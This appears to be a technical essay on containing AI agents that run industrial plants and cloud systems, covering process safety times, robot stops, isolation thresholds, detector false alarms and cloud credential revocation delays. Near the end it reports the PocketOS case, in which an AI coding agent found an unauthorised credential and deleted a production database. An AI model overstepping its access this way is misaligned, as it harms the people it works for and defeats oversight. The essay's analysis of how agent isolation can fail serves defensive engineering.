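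An operator thought the reactor was cooling too slowly. At 0:40 he released the interlock, the logic that held the reactor in its shutdown state, to get the normal cooling water back. He did not realise that this would also stop the nitrogen and therefore the stirring. The cooling coils were only in the lower part of the vessel, as was the thermometer he was watching, so its reading kept falling while the liquid above the coils heated itself. The reactor burst at 2:15, killing one person and injuring 25.

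The process safety time was 95 minutes from the release of the interlock. A high-temperature alarm sounded after 53 minutes, but the operator thought the reading came from the gas above the liquid. At 65 minutes he realised that the stirring had stopped. He took about 14 more minutes to decide to restart the air compressor and another 12 to get it running, which left four minutes.

The interlock controlled both the cooling water and the nitrogen, and the operator wanted to change only one of them. Someone who reconnects an agent after a trip, or resets the trip to let the fallback controller take over, could make the same mistake. Before resetting a trip, operators need a list of everything it is holding in place.

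The delay can also be much longer. At Seveso in Italy, workers stopped a reactor's stirrer early on a Saturday in July 1976 and left the batch for the weekend. More than seven hours later, at about 12:37, a bursting disc gave way and released a cloud containing dioxin, according to HSE's *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*. Without stirring, the hot upper walls probably heated a thin surface layer enough to start the reaction, according to the chemical engineers' institution IChemE. Nobody understood this mechanism at the time, so they could not have accounted for it when calculating a process safety time.

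### A robot that loses its agent

In the second constructed example, a robot arm in a fenced cell moves heavy metal parts from a conveyor to a machine. The agent sends a stream of movement targets, and the robot's controller drives the arm at 2 metres per second. If the targets stop arriving for 200 milliseconds, the controller's watchdog expires and the arm brakes at 5 m/s².

- Travel before the watchdog expires: 2 m/s × 0.2 s = 0.4 metres
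- Travel while braking: 2² / (2 × 5) = 0.4 metres

The arm stops after travelling 0.8 metres in 0.6 seconds. If an obstacle is 0.7 metres ahead when the last target arrives, the arm still hits it at 1 metre per second.

This assumes that the arm keeps moving at full speed until the watchdog expires, which is true if the agent sends speeds or positions far ahead of the arm. If the last target was only 10 centimetres away, the arm would stop there even without a watchdog. An agent that sends only nearby positions is therefore easier to isolate safely.

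Reducing the speed helps more than shortening the watchdog timeout. A 100-millisecond timeout cuts the total from 0.8 to 0.6 metres, but halving the speed cuts it to 0.3 metres, because the braking distance depends on the square of the speed.

Having no watchdog is much worse. According to the robot maker Mecademic's manual, its robots stop when they detect a lost connection, but detection can take from a few milliseconds to several seconds, depending on network activity. In three seconds at 2 metres per second, an arm would travel 6 metres, which is more than most arms can reach, so it would finish its path or hit something first. The robots' optional watchdog lets users set a fixed time limit, and it also covers cases where the controlling program freezes but its connection stays open.

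The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to design machinery so that losing or regaining power or a network connection does not lead to a hazardous situation. The hazards it names include unexpected starts and the fall of moving parts or pieces the machine is holding.

### Three ways to stop a machine

The standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories, which the sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* summarises from the European edition:

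- Category 0 cuts the power to the actuators immediately, so the stop is uncontrolled.
- Category 1 is a controlled stop that cuts the power after the machine has reached a safe state.
- Category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power on.

An emergency stop can be category 0 or 1, but not category 2. The US standard NFPA 79 uses the same three categories, and Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* treats an emergency stop as a category 1 stop.

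The arm in the example needs power to brake within 0.4 metres, because its motors do the braking. In a category 0 stop, which cuts the power, the drive coasts to rest, according to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*. The function that removes a motor's torque is meant to prevent an unexpected start, not to brake. If friction alone slowed the arm at 1 m/s², it would travel 2 metres after the power went off. Robots usually have mechanical brakes that shorten this distance, but emergency stops wear them.

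Gravity is the other problem. DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), guidance from the German accident insurers, warns that the brake inside the motor is usually the only thing holding a stationary vertical axis. It lists jointed-arm robots among the machines at risk. Wear or oil can weaken the brake until the axis sinks or falls. Even a good brake takes time to close, and if it took a tenth of a second, a freely falling axis would drop about 5 centimetres first. If the brake failed, the axis would fall half a metre in about 0.3 seconds.

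DGUV therefore prefers a category 1 stop where the risk assessment allows it. In this stop, the motors bring the axis to rest and the brake only has to hold it. Where people have to work under the axis, DGUV asks for a redundant device to keep it from falling. *Holding brake*, from the motor maker Beckhoff, warns that permanent-magnet holding brakes alone are not approved for protecting people.

Like a valve, the gripper has its own failure position. A spring-closed gripper may hold the part without power, while an electromagnet releases it. A category 1 stop doesn't prevent a drop if cutting the power at the end also releases the part. In that case, the gripper needs a separate power supply, or the arm has to put the part down before the power goes off.

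A category 2 stop is often the gentlest choice for isolating an agent when nobody is inside the fence, because the motors stay on and hold the arm and the part in place. It depends on the robot's controller, so it is unsuitable if an intruder may have reached the controller too.

An emergency stop does not isolate the agent. Under the European Union's regulation, the stop command must stay in force until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one. But if the agent is still connected when an operator restarts the cell, or if old targets remain in a queue, the arm may move toward a position that is no longer appropriate. Someone should block the agent and clear the queue before the restart.

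The emergency stop is also a poor model for the reactor. The regulation exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and cutting all power to the reactor would stop the coolant pump and the stirrer together. The table compares the main isolation actions on both machines. The reactor's feed continues unless the table entry mentions it.

| Action | Reactor | Robot arm at 2 m/s |
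|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's password but leave its session open | Agent keeps changing the coolant | Agent keeps moving the arm |
| Block the agent; controller reads the missing value as zero | Coolant stops; limit after about 7.8 minutes | Arm stops if the value is a speed, but moves to the zero point if it is a position |
| Block the agent; controller holds the last value | Steady until conditions change; limit about 17.3 minutes after the feed change | Arm stops at the last position, or keeps moving if the value is a speed |
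| Block the agent; watchdog starts the fallback | Temperature loop takes over and production continues | Controlled stop within about 0.8 metres |
| Freeze the agent and resume it later | Agent may write a coolant setting based on old readings | Arm may move suddenly toward an old target |
| Full trip, or a category 1 stop | Feed stops, coolant opens fully and the stirrer runs on; unreacted feed still gives off heat | Motors brake the arm, then the power goes off and the brakes hold it |
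| Cut all power to the machine | Coolant pump and stirrer stop; the contents heat up unevenly | Arm coasts or brakes mechanically; the load may drop and a vertical axis may fall |

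## Setting the triggers: an intrusion-response experiment at KTH

A watchdog does not respond to an agent that keeps running but writes bad settings, so the plant needs other triggers for starting a containment action. A very sensitive trigger will repeatedly cut off healthy agents, while a very strict one may leave a hijacked agent in control. The right setting depends on how much harm each mistake would do and how likely the agent is to be faulty when an alarm sounds.

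### How much suspicion is enough

Let p be the probability that the agent is faulty. If the plant isolates a healthy agent, it pays a cost C, such as lost production. If it leaves a faulty agent connected, it suffers a harm H that isolation would have avoided. Isolating therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × H. Isolation is better when:

*p × H > (1 − p) × C*, or equivalently *p > C / (C + H)*

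Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* calls it the classic model of Pauker and Kassirer.

Suppose a faulty agent would do $5 million of avoidable harm. If the only way to isolate it is a full trip that costs $200,000, the threshold is 200,000 / 5,200,000, or 3.8%. If the plant can hand control to a fallback controller for $5,000, the threshold drops to 0.1%. A 1% chance that the agent is faulty therefore justifies the fallback but not the trip, so the milder action should have the more sensitive trigger.

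A plant that has both options should raise the threshold for the trip further. Suppose the fallback prevents 90% of the harm. The trip then prevents only the remaining $500,000 of harm and costs $195,000 more than the fallback, so the threshold for moving from the fallback to a trip is 195,000 / 695,000, or 28%.

In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2021) prove a related result for an office network. Their defender can revoke user certificates, then block suspicious addresses, and finally block all outside access. If higher alarm counts reliably indicate intrusion, the best policy takes each step once the probability of an intrusion passes a threshold, and later steps never have lower thresholds than earlier ones. The model fixes the order of the steps in advance, and the last step stops the intrusion but also shuts down the service. The theorem supports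 graded triggers but doesn't prove that they are best for every plant.

Estimating C and H is the hard part. C should include the risks of stopping and restarting the plant, which can be larger than the lost production. H should include only the harm that isolation prevents. For example, if an intruder has already raised the tank's setpoint to 4.4 metres and nobody restores it, isolating the agent prevents much less than the full $5 million.

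Rough estimates are often good enough. If the true harm were $10 million, the threshold for a trip would be 2.0% instead of 3.8%, and if it were $2.5 million, the threshold would be 7.4%. Neither change would affect the decision when the probability is 0.5% or 50%.

Medicine also has a method for agreeing on the weights as a group. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) asked groups of postgraduate students with healthcare experience to list the harms of acting needlessly and of failing to act. Each student then divided 100 points among the listed harms, and the share given to needless action became the threshold. The threshold for isolating someone who might have COVID-19 was 43%.

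The method is not very precise. Two groups considering the same decision about HIV treatment arrived at thresholds of 24% and more than 40%. The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. In the tuberculosis sessions, students were willing to act at about 36% when they judged individual patients, but at around 50% when they weighed the harms. A plant's operators, managers and security staff could use this method to set thresholds before an emergency, when they have time to argue about them.

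### A defender for two water tanks

The rule needs a value for p. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) shows one way to estimate it. Le and Stadler built a software copy of a small plant network at KTH Royal Institute of Technology. It had three supervisory computers (two operator screens and an engineering workstation) and two PLCs, each controlling a simulated water tank. An attacker started from the business network, scanned the supervisory computers, broke into one, learned how it controlled the PLCs and tampered with a tank.

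An automated defender tried to prevent this. Every 30 seconds, it received six packet counts, one for traffic between the parts of the network and one for each supervisory computer and PLC. It then chose one of seven actions: do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the machine, replaces its credentials and changes its network address. For an agent, this is like revoking its credentials and killing its process at the same time.

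The defender could not observe the attacker directly. The most successful version kept 500 guesses about the state of the network, such as "the attacker controls the workstation and both tanks are normal". After each period, it updated the guesses with a model of the attack and kept more of those that fitted the new packet counts. If 150 of the 500 guesses included a tampered first tank, the defender estimated a 30% chance that the first tank had been tampered with.

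To learn which packet counts fit which situation, Le and Stadler recorded 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, or about 14 days. They calculated that measuring every combination of network state and defender action would take around 100 million periods, or about 95 years, so they measured only how the traffic varied with the attacker's current action.

The defender learned by trial and error to keep a total cost low. A tampered tank cost 10 points per period, and an attacker's progress on a computer cost up to 3.5. Resetting a computer cost 2 points, a tank process 3, and everything 12. Le and Stadler compared the defender with four alternatives:

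- A defender that could see the true state of the network, which set the standard for the others.
- A simple threshold rule that used the same kind of probability estimate.
- A learned defender that received only the latest packet counts.
- A learned defender that received the latest four sets of packet counts.

The defender with 500 guesses did nearly as well as the one with full visibility against all three types of attacker: one that targeted the tanks as quickly as possible, one that explored the network first, and one that avoided recently reset machines. It also beat the two defenders that worked directly from packet counts, and in simulation it beat the threshold rule. Using four sets of counts tended to give worse results than using one, so more data did not help without a good way to interpret it.

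The threshold rule may have been easy to beat. Its thresholds came from the reset costs, which suggests that it reset a tank process when 10 × p exceeded 3, so when the probability p exceeded 30%. The formula C / (C + H) gives the same threshold if C is 3 and H is 10 − 3 = 7, the harm avoided in one period minus the reset cost. But tampering can continue for many periods. Over ten periods, H would be 100 − 3 = 97 and the threshold would fall to 3%. Some of the learned defender's advantage may therefore come from counting harm over more periods, which a plant could also do when it chooses H.

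### What the experiment leaves out

Every test run contained an attacker, which is the biggest problem for anyone setting triggers. A run lasted 50 minutes, but a real plant may go for years without an intrusion. A defender that learned from such frequent attacks would probably reset machines far too readily in normal operation.

The model that the defender uses to update its guesses also includes how the attacker behaves, according to Help Net Security's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*. A real intruder might behave differently, and all 500 guesses could then be wrong. Le and Stadler tested only this network and these types of attack, and acknowledge that they did not study whether the results apply to others.

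They also left operational safety to future work. In their model, resetting a tank process immediately returns it to normal. If a real tank is filled to 4.4 metres, rebooting its PLC doesn't remove any liquid, and the inlet valve may stay open during the reboot. If the defender resets everything, it also restarts the computers that operators would need to check the tanks.

The attacker in the experiment was a network intruder, and there was no AI agent to isolate. Packet counts would be a poor way to detect a hijacked agent, because a command to fill the tank to 4.4 metres can produce as many packets as a command to fill it to 3. Estimating the probability that a machine has been compromised is still useful, and Help Net Security notes that a console could show operators this estimate without any reinforcement learning. For an agent, the estimate would need evidence from the agent's commands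 and tool use.

### False alarms when faults are rare

Suppose a detector checks the agent once a minute and wrongly reports a fault in 0.01% of checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the detector would cause about 53 false isolations a year, or one a week. If it checked every second, the same error rate would cause more than 3,000 a year.

Suppose the agent fails or gets hijacked once every two years, and the detector catches 90% of these cases. It then gives 0.45 correct alarms a year and 53 false ones, so the probability that an alarm is real is only about 0.85%. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on detecting intrusions in industrial systems, distinguishes this probability, called precision, from the false-positive rate, which is the share of normal checks that cause an alarm (0.01% in this example). Precision is the one to use in the threshold rule.

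A probability of 0.85% is above the 0.1% threshold for the fallback and below the 3.8% threshold for a trip. If every alarm starts the fallback, false alarms cost about $260,000 a year and the plant avoids up to $2.25 million of harm. If every alarm starts a trip, the false alarms cost more than $10 million. The detector is therefore a good trigger for the fallback but a very poor one for a trip. The weekly false alarms also test the plant's fallback, although operators may get tired of them and switch the detector off.

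The figure of 53 holds only if false alarms come one at a time. In practice, one odd condition may cause 20 false alarms in a row, and if the agent stays isolated after the first, the plant has only one false isolation. But the 90% detection rate may be too high, because in Hammar and Stadler's measurements, the alerts during attacks by the two more skilled attackers mostly looked like those from periods without an intrusion.

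Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate problem for computer networks in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) gives the example of an organisation that receives 2.5 terabytes of data a day and has a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of the packets. The detector would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can check 12 an hour, so the organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

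An AI agent is much easier to monitor than a network, because it produces far fewer events. If the agent writes one command every five minutes and the gateway checks only those commands, a 0.01% error rate causes about 10 false alarms a year instead of 53. Checking less often is safe only if the agent can't do anything harmful between checks, which the gateway can ensure by being the only route to the controllers.

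### Voting between detectors

A plant can use three detectors instead of one and isolate the agent only when at least two agree. Safety instrumented systems often combine three sensors this way. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least two detectors give a false alarm in the same minute is about 3 × 0.0001², or 0.000003%. This gives about 0.016 false isolations a year, or one every 63 years.

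The table compares voting rules for detectors that each miss 10% of faults, again with independent errors.

| The plant isolates the agent when | False isolations a year | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| The only detector gives an alarm | 53 | 10% |
| Any of three detectors gives an alarm | 158 | 0.1% |
| Two of three agree | 0.016 | 2.8% |
| All three agree | Practically none | 27% |

Requiring two out of three detectors to agree gives fewer false alarms and fewer missed faults than using one detector if their errors are independent, but often they aren't. All three may read the same level sensor or run on the same server. Detectors trained on the same data may all mistake the same unusual but harmless situation for a fault. Unannounced maintenance could also set off all three.

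Even a small overlap makes false isolations much more common than this calculation predicts. If 1% of each detector's false alarms have a cause that affects all three, that adds 0.53 false isolations a year, and the total is more than 30 times the figure for independent detectors. With a 5% overlap, the total is about 2.6 a year. Both totals are still far below the 53 a year from a single detector.

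Overlap between the detectors' errors can change the right response to an alarm. If their errors are independent and both detectors raise an alarm, the probability that the agent is faulty is about 97%. With a 1% overlap, the probability is about 47%, still above the 28% threshold for a trip calculated earlier. With a 5% overlap, it is about 16%, so the plant should stay on the fallback and investigate. Engineers can seldom measure the overlap in advance, because they would have to wait years for enough joint false alarms. The best precaution is probably to use detectors that work from different data.

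Requiring the same detector to give two alarms in a row is simpler, but consecutive readings tend to share their errors even more. Waiting for the second alarm also takes another minute, which is a large share of the time available, since full cooling stopped being enough after six minutes in the reactor without coolant.

### Which signals to use

Five signals are especially useful for an agent that writes settings through a gateway. The examples use the tank, whose setpoint is normally 3 metres.

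| Signal | Example | What it misses | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command outside fixed limits | Agent requests 4.4 metres when the limit is 4 | Harmful commands within the limits | Unusual days that need unusual settings |
| Fast change | Agent raises the setpoint by a metre in one step | Slow changes | A real jump in demand |
| Disagreement with a process model | Level rises when the model predicts a steady level | Harmful changes that the model predicts correctly | Worn equipment or an outdated model |
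| Unusual tool use | Agent starts to scan the network | Misuse of its usual tools | A software update or a new task |
| Lost heartbeat | Agent's counter stops rising | An agent that keeps running and gives bad commands | Network faults and restarts |

Command limits and limits on the rate of change are the easiest to use, because the gateway can refuse the command and prevent the harm immediately. A single refusal is also weak evidence that something is wrong with the agent, since a healthy agent can make a mistake, but repeated refusals are more suspicious. A plant could log the first refusal, alert an operator after the second and start the fallback after the third within an hour.

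An intruder who knows the limits can stay within them and still raise the tank's level from 3 metres to 4.4 metres. At 2 centimetres an hour, this takes 70 hours, and no single step looks alarming. The gateway therefore also needs a limit on the total change, like the one Joo and Kim used.

A process model can catch problems that never appear in the commands. For example, it could calculate the expected level in a tank from the flows in and out and compare it with the sensor reading. But a mismatch does not show that the agent is at fault, because the sensor or the valve may have failed. If the sensor has failed and the fallback controller also reads it, isolating the agent won't help. The plant needs a second sensor or an operator at the tank.

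Unusual tool use is a valuable trigger because it can appear before anything physical happens. An agent that has spent months reading levels and writing one setpoint has little reason to look for passwords. But it is hard to decide what counts as unusual. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a similar problem in network security. Systems that look for known attack patterns are precise but miss new attacks, while systems that flag departures from normal behaviour can catch new attacks but give more false alarms. A short list of forbidden actions, such as opening a password file, would give fewer false alarms than a general measure of unusual behaviour.

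A lost heartbeat should trigger a handover to the fallback without a probability estimate. The agent is no longer controlling the plant, whatever the reason, so the handover causes almost no extra disruption. A lost heartbeat should start a trip only if the fallback is also unavailable.

Combining signals can make a stricter trigger possible. In the earlier example, a single alarm means a 0.85% probability that the agent is faulty. Suppose the agent then does something 100 times as common in hijacked agents as in healthy ones. If the two signals have independent errors, the odds rise from about 1 to 117 to about 100 to 117, a probability of 46%. The first alarm justifies the fallback, and the two together justify a trip. Nobody has good data on how hijacked industrial agents behave, so a factor like 100 would be a judgement, and engineers should test whether a factor of 10 would lead to a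 different action. In this example it would, because the probability would be only about 8%.

### Startups and batch transfers

Thresholds that work in steady operation can fail when the plant starts up. Suppose the tank's detector gives an alarm when the level changes by more than 10 centimetres a minute. When operators fill the empty tank with the inlet fully open, the level rises by 50 centimetres a minute, so the alarm sounds every time. A process model fitted to steady operation may also be wrong during startup. Similarly, anomaly detectors for computer networks that are trained on benchmark data rarely work well on the full variety of real traffic.

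It is better to give the detector separate limits for each phase than to switch it off during startup, which is already riskier than normal running. While the tank fills, the detector could allow the level to rise by up to 60 centimetres a minute but raise an alarm if it passes 3.2 metres.

The cost of isolation also changes with the state of the plant. Suppose the agent is moving a batch from one vessel to another, and stopping halfway would spoil material worth $150,000. Even switching to the fallback then costs $155,000, so the threshold for doing so rises from 0.1% to 3.0%. A single alarm, at a probability of 0.85%, no longer justifies the switch. If the transfer will finish in ten minutes, the plant can block new tasks and isolate the agent when the transfer ends. With stronger evidence, the plant should stop the transfer and accept the loss. A fallback that could complete the transfer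 would avoid this choice and may be a better investment than a more accurate detector.

The trigger system has to get the plant's state from the PLC or an operator. If it relied on the agent, a hijacked agent could falsely report a startup to obtain the wider limits. An intruder could also wait for a real startup, so the wider limits should expire automatically when the startup is due to end.

### Automatic cut-off or human confirmation

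Even with good signals, a plant has to decide whether an alarm should isolate the agent immediately or only after a person approves. Le and Stadler consider automated responses highly important but note that OT security guidelines leave the response largely to human operators.

Speed is the main argument for an automatic cut-off. In a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen, an AI model got from the edge of an industrial network to its control zone within minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. The equipment may leave even less time to respond. The robot arm in the earlier example needed a response within a fraction of a second, while the reactor's operator took three minutes just to find the cause of an alarm.

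Human confirmation can help because an operator may have information the detector lacks, such as that a technician cleaning a sensor is causing the strange readings. Automatic isolation also gives intruders a new way to do harm, because anyone who can fake the alarm can disconnect the agent or, if the trigger is badly chosen, shut down the plant. An automated defender that can reset PLCs would itself be an attractive target.

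Human confirmation can be less reliable than it seems, though. In the example with one detector, there are about 117 false alarms for each real one. An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every hijacking. Erbacher cites a survey by the security company FireEye in which 37% of respondents received more than 10,000 alerts a month, and about half of the alerts were false. People working under those conditions are unlikely to examine each alert carefully.

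The threshold rule can help settle the dispute. Let D be the extra harm that a faulty agent does while the plant waits for a person to answer. If the person always decides correctly, asking first prevents an expected loss of (1 − p) × C from false isolations and adds an expected harm of p × D. The plant should therefore act without asking when p exceeds C / (C + D). This is the original rule, except that it now counts only the harm caused by the delay.

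For the fallback, C is $5,000. If a five-minute delay would add $1 million of harm, the threshold is 0.5%, so a single alarm at 0.85% should start the fallback automatically. Once the fallback is running, waiting does much less harm. If five more minutes would add $20,000 and going on to a trip costs $195,000, the threshold is 91%, so a person should confirm the trip first. People sometimes decide wrongly, so asking them is worth less than this calculation assumes, and the true thresholds are somewhat lower.

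The best general arrangement is therefore an automatic fallback, after which a person decides whether to trip the plant. This doesn't work if the plant has no fallback or if the fallback can't control the situation. In those cases, the process safety time limits how long the plant can wait for a person.

In these cases, it can help to set a time limit after which the trip goes ahead unless an operator has cancelled it, so a missed call or an absent operator doesn't leave the agent in control. On the reactor without coolant, the temperature alarm sounded after 2.3 minutes. If the operator has two minutes to cancel and the coolant valve takes 30 seconds to open, full cooling starts after 4.8 minutes, 1.2 minutes before it would stop being enough. With the robot arm, there is no time for this delay, so its controlled stop has to be automatic.

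None of these arrangements should delay the safety instrumented system, which should trip at its limit without waiting for anyone to decide whether the agent is to blame.

The person who confirms a trip also needs clear authority to do so at any hour, which the operators at Yokkaichi seem to have lacked. If confirmation requires a manager who may be asleep, the plant should count the time to wake them as part of the delay when estimating D.

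## Agents in a public cloud: the AWS outage of October 2025

How quickly an order to isolate an agent takes effect depends on where the agent runs. Many companies would run theirs in a public cloud, on computers that they rent from a provider and manage over the internet. In October 2025, a long outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was an unplanned test of what equipment does when it loses a cloud-hosted controller. The outage also impaired some of the functions that a customer would need to stop an agent.

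### What failed at AWS

The outage lasted about 14 and a half hours, from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October until 2:20 pm the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. It started in the Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. AWS runs several copies of a program that keeps DynamoDB's entry up to date.

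One copy was running far behind. It had checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but before it wrote the list, another copy wrote an even newer one. The late copy overwrote that list with its older one, which the other copy then deleted as outdated. This left the directory with no address for DynamoDB. The software could not repair the error, so engineers stepped in and restored the addresses by 2:25 am.

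A cloud agent can make the same mistake. It might read a tank's level, be delayed, and write a setpoint after an operator has changed it. The command gateway should therefore check a command's age as well as its value.

DynamoDB recovered by 2:40 am, but the failures it had set off lasted until the afternoon. AWS's health checks, which take faulty machines out of service, began to remove healthy ones because new machines had not yet received their network settings. These removals were false isolations, like those an oversensitive detector would cause. Engineers turned off part of the automatic response at 9:36 am, and AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity the checks can remove. A plant with many agents could set a similar limit, so that one bad detector can't switch every process to its fallback at once.

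### Beds, a warehouse and car factories

The best-documented effects on physical devices were on beds. Eight Sleep sells mattress covers that owners set to between 55 and 110°F (13 and 43°C) through an app. SlashGear's *The Amazon Web Services Outage Even Broke People's Beds* reports that owners found their beds unresponsive during the outage, including one who wrote that his girlfriend's side was stuck at 110°F. *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea* reports that some beds also stayed locked in an inclined position. These details come from social media posts, but the company's chief executive confirmed the failure and apologised. The bed stuck at 110°F suggests that the device kept its last setting.

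The covers have their own temperature buttons, though these evidently didn't help everyone. BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025) reports that Eight Sleep began releasing an "outage mode" on the Tuesday, a day after the apology. The app can now use Bluetooth to turn the bed on and off and adjust its position when the servers are down. Since the company needed only about a day, the hardware could probably do this all along, and the beds had lacked a manual fallback because nobody had written the software for one.

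There is much less evidence from industry. Volkswagen's production platform runs on AWS, connects 43 plants and hosts more than 1,200 AI applications, but the outage led to no immediate, widespread reports of car factories stopping, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Amazon's AWS outage exposes automotive production's digital vulnerability*. The article's more convincing explanation is that factories run many of their time-critical operations on computers inside the plant. It also partly credits lucky timing, since it was night in North America and early morning in Europe, but the outage lasted from 2:48 am to 5:20 pm on the US East Coast, or 8:48 am to 11:20 pm in Germany, and so covered most of the working day in both places on a Monday. German factories may also have used AWS regions that kept working.

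The closest industrial case is a forum post, quoted by GeekWire, in which an Amazon warehouse worker described a whole day of downtime and ten hours of waiting for the system to return. No reliable account of a factory or process plant losing control of its equipment in this outage has turned up. The outage therefore supports the case for local controllers, but it doesn't show how well a plant handles losing a cloud agent halfway through a task.

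### Stopping an agent in the company's own account

An agent in a company's AWS account usually works under a role, a named set of permissions. When the agent's program takes on the role, AWS issues temporary credentials. According to AWS, these last one hour by default and can last up to 12 hours. The credentials stay valid until they expire, but AWS checks the permissions behind them at every request.

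The table gives the delay for each way of stopping the agent. The figures come from three AWS pages, *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* and *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*. These pages cover AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, and details may differ elsewhere. The entries for keys, stopping and snapshots are general expectations, not published times.

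| Action | Delay | What can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the role all permissions | Possibly a few minutes | Access through any other credentials the agent has |
| Revoke the role's sessions | Possibly a few minutes | Sessions that start more than about 30 seconds after the order |
| Disable a long-term access key | Probably similar to other permission changes | Temporary credentials that the agent already obtained |
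| Tighten the machine's own firewall rules (its security group) | Immediate for new connections | Many existing connections |
| Block the traffic with a network access control list (ACL) | Immediate | Commands that have already left the agent's network |
| Stop the machine | As long as it takes to shut down | Commands in a queue, and copies of the agent elsewhere |
| Take a snapshot of the disk | Does not stop the agent | The agent, which keeps running |

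Revoking a role's sessions in an emergency can fail to stop an agent. AWS denies access to everyone who assumed the role before the revocation or within about 30 seconds after it, but sessions that start later work normally. This protects well against a thief who copied some credentials and can't get new ones. An agent on the company's own machine can often assume the role again, so it may regain access within a minute unless the team also denies the role its permissions. Revocation also has no effect on long-term keys.

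Preventing the agent from starting new sessions doesn't end its current session, which can continue for up to 12 hours. The team therefore has to change what the agent's role may do, and should do this by adding an explicit denial. If the team only removes permissions, the agent may keep access that a particular database or storage area grants it directly. The denial applies to everyone who uses the role, so each agent should have its own.

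A firewall rule can take much longer to cut off an agent than it appears to. When someone tightens a security group, AWS lets tracked connections continue until they time out. By default, this happens after 350 seconds without traffic on the newest machines and after five days on most others. An agent that sends a command every five minutes would never reach either limit, so its connection could stay open indefinitely. A network ACL breaks existing connections, but it covers a whole section of the company's cloud network. If the agent has its own section, the team can cut it off without disconnecting anything else.

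Other providers have similar delays. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives about two minutes for a typical policy change and several minutes, possibly hours, for a change in group membership. Removing someone from a group generally takes longer to spread than adding them, which is a problem for containment because it depends on removing access quickly.

### When the provider's controls fail too

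Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy during the outage, so an agent on one of them could have kept working if it didn't need any of the failed services. According to AWS, some customers could not sign in to the management console until 1:25 am, and customers could not open support cases until 2:40 am. Some physical servers also lost contact with the system that manages them, which blocked changes such as shutting down the virtual machines they hosted. AWS had restored contact with all of these servers by 5:28 am. In the worst case, a customer with a hijacked agent could not have signed in, stopped the virtual machine or asked AWS for help.

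Permissions have a similar weakness, because AWS keeps the master copy for all its commercial regions in Northern Virginia and the other regions work from read-only copies. If a region loses contact with the master copy, credentials there mostly keep working and programs can obtain new temporary ones for at least 24 hours, but the owner may be unable to remove any permissions. This design suits a web shop, which should stay open during a fault, but it could also let a hijacked agent keep its access when the owner tries to revoke it. AWS's account of the October outage describes sign-in errors but doesn't mention failed permission changes, so it's unclear whether anyone was unable to remove permissions that night.

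Central, company-wide policies don't avoid the problem, because AWS manages those from Northern Virginia too, according to AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1*. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* advises customers to keep permission changes out of the critical parts of their applications, because the changes take time to spread. An emergency stop is critical, so a plant that relies only on a policy change to stop an agent is going against this advice.

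### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Even a working cloud control may be too slow. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't work. It searched for another, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The deletion took a single request and nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is fast for a person but dozens of times longer than the deletion took.

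The two companies disagree about some of the causes. Crane wrote that Railway's credentials could not be limited to particular tasks. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in Railway's account of the case, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower credentials existed but that the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data and changed its interface so that a deletion can be undone for 48 hours.

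No industrial equipment was involved, but the case matters for plants. The agent used a credential that nobody had given it, so denying all permissions to the agent's own role would not have stopped the request. Railway's remedy of a waiting period has only a rough equivalent in a plant, where the gateway's limits on setpoint changes give people time to notice a problem but no way to undo an overflow.

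### One setpoint command from the cloud to the valve

Suppose a cloud agent wants to raise the level in the tank from 3 metres to 3.4. In a typical arrangement, the command takes these steps:

1. The agent's program sends the new setpoint to a message queue in the cloud, using its temporary credentials.
2. AWS checks the permissions and the queue stores the command.
3. A program at the plant collects the command over a connection that the plant itself opened, so the firewall lets it in.
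4. The command gateway checks the value, the size of the step and the age of the command.
5. The gateway writes 3.4 metres to the PLC, which opens the inlet valve further.

A network ACL around the agent's machine (step 1) and a deny policy (step 2) both stop new commands, but neither removes commands already in the queue. In the October outage, part of AWS's system for processing queued messages failed, and the company finished clearing the backlog at 6 am. A command sent at midnight could therefore have reached a plant six hours late. Blocking the agent at the gateway (step 4) stops both queued and new commands, whatever credentials the sender used.

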